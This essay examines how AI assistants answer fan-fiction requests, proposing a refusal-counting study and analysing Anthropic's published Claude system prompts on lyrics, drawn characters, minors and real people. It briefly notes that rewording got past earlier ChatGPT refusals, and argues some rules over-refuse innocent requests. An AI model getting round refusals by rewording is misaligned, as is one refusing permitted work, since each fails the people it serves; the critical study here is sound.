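If an assistant refuses only Harry and Draco and the pair from the little-known novel, it is probably responding to copyright. If it refuses only the two famous pairs, their fame is the more likely reason. A high refusal rate for all four would suggest that the romance or some other part of the plot is the reason. The prompts about the little-known novel would have to name the book and its author, since the assistant may not recognise the characters otherwise. The researcher should also use several pairs of each kind, in case an assistant has a rule about Harry Potter alone.

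Each wording should appear with every pair, so that a loaded word affects all the pairs equally. Half the prompts could also ask for the original author's style. That would show whether the July refusals extend to fan fiction itself or only to imitating the author's style.

The count has to distinguish the things an assistant can do short of writing the story:

| Response to the request for Harry and Draco | Count it as |
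|---|---|
| Writes the story | Story |
| Writes it and adds that Rowling owns the characters | Story with a disclaimer |
| Writes about two invented men instead | Substitution |
| Declines and only offers a different story | Refusal with an offer |
| Declines, or breaks off partway | Refusal |

By this count, the Steinbeck response in July was a substitution, though such responses were called refusals in the headlines. An assistant that always substituted invented characters would have a refusal rate of zero, even though it never wrote the story the fan asked for.

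Sorting thousands of responses by hand is slow, so a researcher would probably have another model sort them and then check a sample. OpenAI describes a similar method on its alignment blog for testing its models against the Model Spec. It gives an automated grader the conversation, the Model Spec and a rubric, then takes the median of five scores for each response. Repeated grading makes the scores steadier, but it doesn't measure how the assistant's responses to the same prompt vary, so a test of fan fiction needs repeated responses too.

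The researcher should start a new conversation for each prompt and turn off memory, because a user's earlier chats can affect the answer. They should also record the date, country, subscription and model. The free and paid versions of ChatGPT gave different answers about pairings in 2023, and in July 2026 only paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. The API makes it easy to send thousands of prompts, but it bypasses the app's system prompt, so at least some of the test has to run in the app that fans use.

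One round would collect 200 responses from each of five assistants for each of four kinds of characters, or 4,000 in total. A second round a few weeks later would bring the total to 8,000 and could catch a change like the one in July, with responses from both versions of the assistant on record.

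## Anthropic's instructions to Claude: characters may be written but not drawn

OpenAI never explained in writing why ChatGPT stopped imitating authors. Anthropic gives users of its assistant, Claude, more information by publishing the main part of Claude's system prompt. Willison (2026) calls Anthropic the only major AI lab to do this for its chat products, and its archive of these prompts goes back to July 2024.

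One of these prompts, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, deals with existing characters directly. (Anthropic translates the titles of these pages, but the instructions are in English.) Claude is "happy to write creative content involving fictional characters" but may not draw a known character. Nothing in the prompt prevents Claude from writing the bookshop story, since Harry and Draco are fictional adults and the story copies no text. If the user also wanted a picture of Harry hanging up the shop sign, Claude would have to decline.

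### The two bans

Under the first ban, Claude may not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part, except for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. The second ban covers pictures, including book covers, logos and characters. Claude has no dedicated image generator, but it can draw by writing code, for example in SVG, a format that describes a picture as shapes and lines. The ban applies to these drawings and to pictures made of typed text.

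Anthropic wrote both bans to withstand the kind of rewording that got past ChatGPT's refusals in 2023 and 2026. Under the September prompt, Claude treats a description that clearly identifies a character as if the user had given the name. After it declines to supply lyrics or a passage, it also declines narrower versions of the request for the rest of the conversation.

Claude may still draw characters it has invented, generic subjects, the user's own artwork and works in the public domain. It may not draw a studio's modern redesign of such a work, so the Mickey Mouse of 1928 should be allowed but not today's version. Unlike Google's block on Disney characters, the ban doesn't depend on who has complained, so it covers DreamWorks' Shrek as well as Disney's Elsa.

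### The birthday banner

In Anthropic's worked example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog running very fast, and adds that their son loves "that little guy". The parent never names Sonic, the hero of Sega's video games, but Claude recognises him. It declines in one sentence, without saying which details identified him, and instead draws a skateboarding axolotl with a comet's tail.

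The axolotl is deliberately unlike Sonic. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to draw a green hedgehog in different shoes, because people would still recognise the character. After declining to draw Sonic, Claude also may not describe how he looks or tell the user how to make a drawing more like him. In a second example, a user asks for the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. Claude offers to design a different picture-book cover in a similar spirit, with bold, hand-painted colours, or to discuss the original's design. Anthropic evidently lets Claude borrow Eric Carle's general style but not draw his caterpillar.

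In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) sent Fable 5.1 the parent's request. Claude drew the axolotl and repeated the example almost word for word, with "blazing" in place of "grinding". This shows Claude follows the prompt, but it's weak evidence about other characters, because Claude could copy the answer from its instructions. A request for a small yellow creature that shoots lightning would be a better test.

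Claude also refused the banner request from another user, who was on a free account, but then offered an original blue hedgehog with the same speedy spirit. This is close to the disguised Sonic that the Fable 5.1 prompt forbids, so that user may have been talking to a different model.

The example also shows a problem with recognising characters from descriptions. Copyright doesn't protect the mere idea of a blue hedgehog. The parent's remark about "that little guy" means the request is probably for Sonic, but a child might love an ordinary hedgehog from a picture book and want it in blue. Claude could ask which hedgehog the parent means, but in the example it doesn't, and the boy gets an axolotl.

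Claude has to judge the finished picture, which is harder with Draco than with Harry. A man with round glasses and a lightning-shaped scar is clearly Harry. Draco has no such mark, so a blond man in a jumper behind a shop counter could be anyone. The prompt therefore seems to allow that picture, at least until the user asks for a caption with his name.

### Whether the reason for the drawing ban also covers stories

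The one legal reason Anthropic gives for refusing to draw characters is that "a character is protected on its own", so changing the pose, colours, style or scene doesn't make the drawing original. This is broadly right under US law. Sonic, for example, would easily pass the courts' tests for protected characters, and an artist who draws him on skis has still copied him.

But the same is true in prose. Judge Batts protected Holden Caulfield, a character from a novel, even though Colting's sequel had a new plot set 60 years later. If the reason were enough by itself, it would rule out a Sonic story and the bookshop story too.

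Other arguments for treating drawings and stories differently are stronger. A drawing of Sonic reproduces most of what makes him distinctive, and a Sonic banner serves the same purpose as an official one from a party shop. A story has to add a plot and dialogue, which gives it more room to comment on the original. Pictures are also easier to mistake for the owner's work. Disney's planned licence to OpenAI left out written stories, which is some evidence that owners see a bigger market in pictures.

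Banning writing about existing characters would also hurt users much more than banning drawings of them. People who want a picture of Sonic can go to an assistant with a proper image generator. If Claude refused to write about existing characters, it would have to turn down most fan fiction, along with parodies and homework such as a diary entry by a character from a set book.

However, the banner is for one party, and Sega loses at most the price of a banner. The drawing ban also has no exception for parody. In 2019, fans mocked Sonic's design in the trailer for his first film so widely that the studio changed it. A cartoon making fun of that design would have a good claim to fair use, but Claude would have to refuse to draw it.

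Fable 5.1's instructions don't limit how much of an existing plot Claude may reuse in writing. They would allow a sequel outline like the one Judge Stein examined, as long as Claude copied no passages. A court might well find such an outline riskier than the banner.

The split between writing and drawing is a reasonable guess about which outputs owners will object to and which ones users would miss most. But the stated reason doesn't explain the split, and a model that followed that reason might become cautious about characters in stories as well. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this, because in September it added a note in brackets to the line on fictional characters that a separate rule covers drawing them.

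### Six requests under the September prompt

| Request | Rule that decides it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A short story about Sonic | Claude may write about fictional characters | Writes it |
| A drawing of Sonic | Claude may not draw known characters | Declines and draws something unrelated |
| A story built around quoted song lyrics | No lyrics, even in part, unless published before 1929 | Writes a story without the lyrics |
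| A page of canon pasted in for continuation | Claude may write about the characters but not reproduce passages | Continues it in new words |
| A romance between school-age characters | No romantic content involving anyone under 18 | Refuses |
| A story about a real band | Claude avoids content involving real, named public figures | Probably declines |

The first two are clear when they come up separately. If a user asks for an illustrated Sonic story, Claude should write the text and leave him out of the pictures. It's less clear what Claude should do if the user asks for a drawing first, because Claude isn't allowed to list Sonic's features after declining, and a story would naturally mention his blue spines and red shoes. The sensible reading is that Anthropic wants to stop Claude from guiding someone towards a copy, which a story doesn't do. The prompt also doesn't cover requests to describe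 Sonic for another company's image generator.

Fans call a story built around lyrics a songfic. Claude could name the song, since copyright doesn't cover titles, and could describe its mood and have Harry and Draco dance to it. It couldn't quote the chorus or even the last line, although a short quotation can be fair use. If the user pastes in the lyrics and asks only for the scenes between the verses, Claude could write those scenes and leave gaps for the lyrics, though the prompt neither allows nor forbids this.

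A songwriter may have more trouble. The rule on pictures expressly allows a person's own artwork, but the rule on lyrics has no matching exception. Anthropic tells Claude not to believe someone who pastes lines one at a time and calls them their own song, which makes sense if the user is trying to extract a hit single. Claude presumably has to tell that user from a real songwriter by whether it recognises the words.

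The pasted page of canon is the hardest of the six. Suppose the user pastes the last page of a chapter from a Harry Potter novel and types "continue". The most accurate continuation is Rowling's next page, which Claude may not reproduce. Claude may write a new scene, and a user who writes "continue, but Draco tells the truth this time" clearly wants one. If the user asks for the same page from Draco's point of view, Claude has to decide how much of Rowling's dialogue to keep. Keeping all of it would reproduce much of the passage, while rewriting every line would lose the conversation the user wanted to see from his side.

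The rule on minors applies equally to original characters and has nothing to do with copyright. It covers romance as well as sex, so on a literal reading Claude couldn't write a first kiss between two 16-year-olds, though such scenes are common in novels for teenagers. Harry kisses Ginny Weasley at school, for example. A rule this broad will block some innocent stories, but it means Claude doesn't have to decide how much longing makes a scene about two teenagers unacceptable.

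Many requests don't give the characters' ages. AO3's volunteers give authors the benefit of the doubt, but Anthropic tells Claude to be more cautious. If Claude notices that it is reinterpreting a request to make it acceptable, it should take this as a sign to refuse. A request for "a Drarry romance" is ambiguous because Harry and Draco appear in canon both as boys and as fathers. A user can avoid the problem by saying from the start that the characters are in their thirties. Adding this after a refusal may not work, since Claude must then treat later requests in the same conversation with extreme caution.

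Claude "avoids" writing about real, named public figures such as the members of BTS, which is softer than the instruction that it "never" writes romance involving minors. The wording doesn't distinguish between a love story about two members of the band and a comic sketch about their tour bus. It also doesn't address singers who have died, or a band whose members the user has renamed but described closely. Free ChatGPT in 2023 did nearly the opposite, writing the BTS romance but refusing several fictional couples.

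No published rule stops Claude from imitating an author's style either, and Claude was still doing so in July. If Claude applies the September text as written, a user could ask for the bookshop story in Rowling's voice, as long as it contains none of her sentences.

### A cut-off that is two years behind US law

Works published in 1930 entered the US public domain on 1 January 2026, after 95 years of copyright, so anyone in the United States may now use works from 1930 or earlier. Anthropic's exception stops at the end of 1928. That cutoff was correct in 2024, but it will be three years out of date on 1 January 2027 unless Anthropic changes it.

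In Britain, copyright usually lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the date of publication can be misleading there.

| Work | First published | US copyright in 2026 | UK copyright in 2026 | May Claude quote it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Waste Land* | 1922 | Expired | Protected | Yes |
| "Singin' in the Rain" | 1929 | Expired | Protected | No |
| "Georgia on My Mind" | 1930 | Expired | Protected | No |
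| *Pride and Prejudice* | 1813 | Expired | Expired | Not on a literal reading |

T. S. Eliot died in 1965, so his poem is under copyright in Britain until the end of 2035, yet the prompt lets Claude recite it to a user in London. For the two songs, Claude is stricter than US law. A margin of a year or two could be useful, because Anthropic has Claude rely on its own memory of a work's date and decline when it isn't sure. But Anthropic doesn't present 1929 as a margin and may have used an outdated cutoff.

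The last row looks like a drafting mistake. The ban includes passages from books, but the exception covers only lyrics and poems. Under a literal reading, Claude could recite a Keats ode but would have to refuse to recite Mr Darcy's first proposal, which has been free to copy for much longer than "Singin' in the Rain". A fan who wanted to rewrite that scene from Darcy's side could be refused the original text. The rule on pictures doesn't have this gap, since it allows public-domain works in general.

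### Earlier prompts and the music publishers' suit

The permission to write about fictional characters is older than the two bans. It was already in Anthropic's 2025 prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Its wording has barely changed since then, although the rules around it have changed.

| Prompt | Fictional characters in stories | Bans on lyrics and drawing | Romance involving minors |
|---|---|---|---|
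| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, 2025 | Allowed | No | General caution about minors |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Allowed | No | Never |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Allowed | No | Never |
| Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | Allowed | No | Never |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Allowed | Yes | Never |
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.7, 9 November 2026 | Allowed | No | Never |

The last column shows the change that affects fan fiction most. In 2025, Claude had to be cautious about creative content that someone could use to sexualise children, which still allowed an innocent school romance. By the April prompt in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), this had become a ban on all romantic content involving anyone under 18.

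Fable 5.1's prompt replaced the one in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), which has no section on lyrics or drawings. The new section appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training its models on databases of song lyrics, and Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence. Anthropic does not appear to have said that the suit led to the change.

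The link is plausible for the lyrics. The ban on them is unusually detailed and covers even a melody written out note by note, and a company being sued over lyrics has an obvious interest in not printing more of them. The ban wouldn't answer a complaint about training, but it could help Anthropic argue that Claude doesn't compete with lyric sites. The drawing ban has less to do with music. Willison suggests that Fable may have become good enough at SVG drawings for them to be a concern. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) also show that the prompt has the same date as the launch of Fable 5.1, so Anthropic may have been planning the new section before the suit.

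Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over lyrics in October 2023, and in January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics while the case continued. Those safeguards must have been outside the published prompts, perhaps in training or in filters. After the September change, one user complained that Claude had long refused to translate even single verses of old songs.

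Some of these instructions may already have been in parts of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes a leaked version that includes the published core along with Claude's instructions for memory and other tools. The leaked version reportedly already barred lyrics and poems and capped the length of quotations. If so, Anthropic made part of an existing rule public in September, and the lawsuit had less to do with the change than the dates suggest.

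### Which users the rules reach

The two bans don't cover every model in Anthropic's own app. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which Anthropic revised on 30 October and again on 9 November, contains neither. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to help by default and to decline only when there is a concrete risk of serious harm, which a Sonic banner doesn't pose. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has the same default and also lacks the bans. Anthropic updated both prompts more than two months after it wrote the section for Fable 5.1, so it had the chance to add the bans.

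A user who switches models in the middle of a conversation can therefore come under different written rules. The model can also change without the user choosing it, because Opus 5 answers when a safeguard on Fable flags a request. Anthropic says these safeguards, which it built mainly for subjects such as cybersecurity, sometimes flag harmless requests.

Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable public model for ten weeks, until Fable 5.2 took its place on 9 November. Anthropic writes a separate prompt for each model, so the September wording may not apply to Fable 5.2.

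These rules don't apply to developers who use Claude directly. Anthropic states that its published prompts cover the Claude website and phone apps and that updates to them don't apply to the API. A writing app built on Fable 5.1 might draw Sonic, or its developer might have added a stricter ban. Some evidence suggests that the prompt makes a difference. When Anthropic tested Opus 5, the safety instructions in the website's prompt improved its handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a prompt. Those tests didn't cover copyright, and the model's training could produce some of the same refusals without the prompt. A developer could test the prompt's effect by sending the banner request to Fable 5.1 with and without the September prompt.

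Even users of the app can't see everything that affects a request. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentions, Claude replied that Anthropic adds further instructions depending on which features, such as web search, are switched on. The published prompt also mentions an "ip_reminder" (presumably short for "intellectual property"), one of several messages that Anthropic may insert, for example when a moderation filter flags something. The prompt doesn't include the reminder's wording or triggers, so a fan can't tell whether Harry and Draco's names would set it off.

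Anthropic's more general documents don't settle the matter. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values it wants Claude to have and lists both creative expression and intellectual property rights among the things Claude should weigh. Its usage policy, like OpenAI's terms of use, forbids using the service to infringe intellectual property, which leaves the fair use question open. The policy has also long barred sexually explicit content, so Claude could refuse to write an explicit version of the bookshop story even though the system prompt has no rule against such scenes between adult characters.
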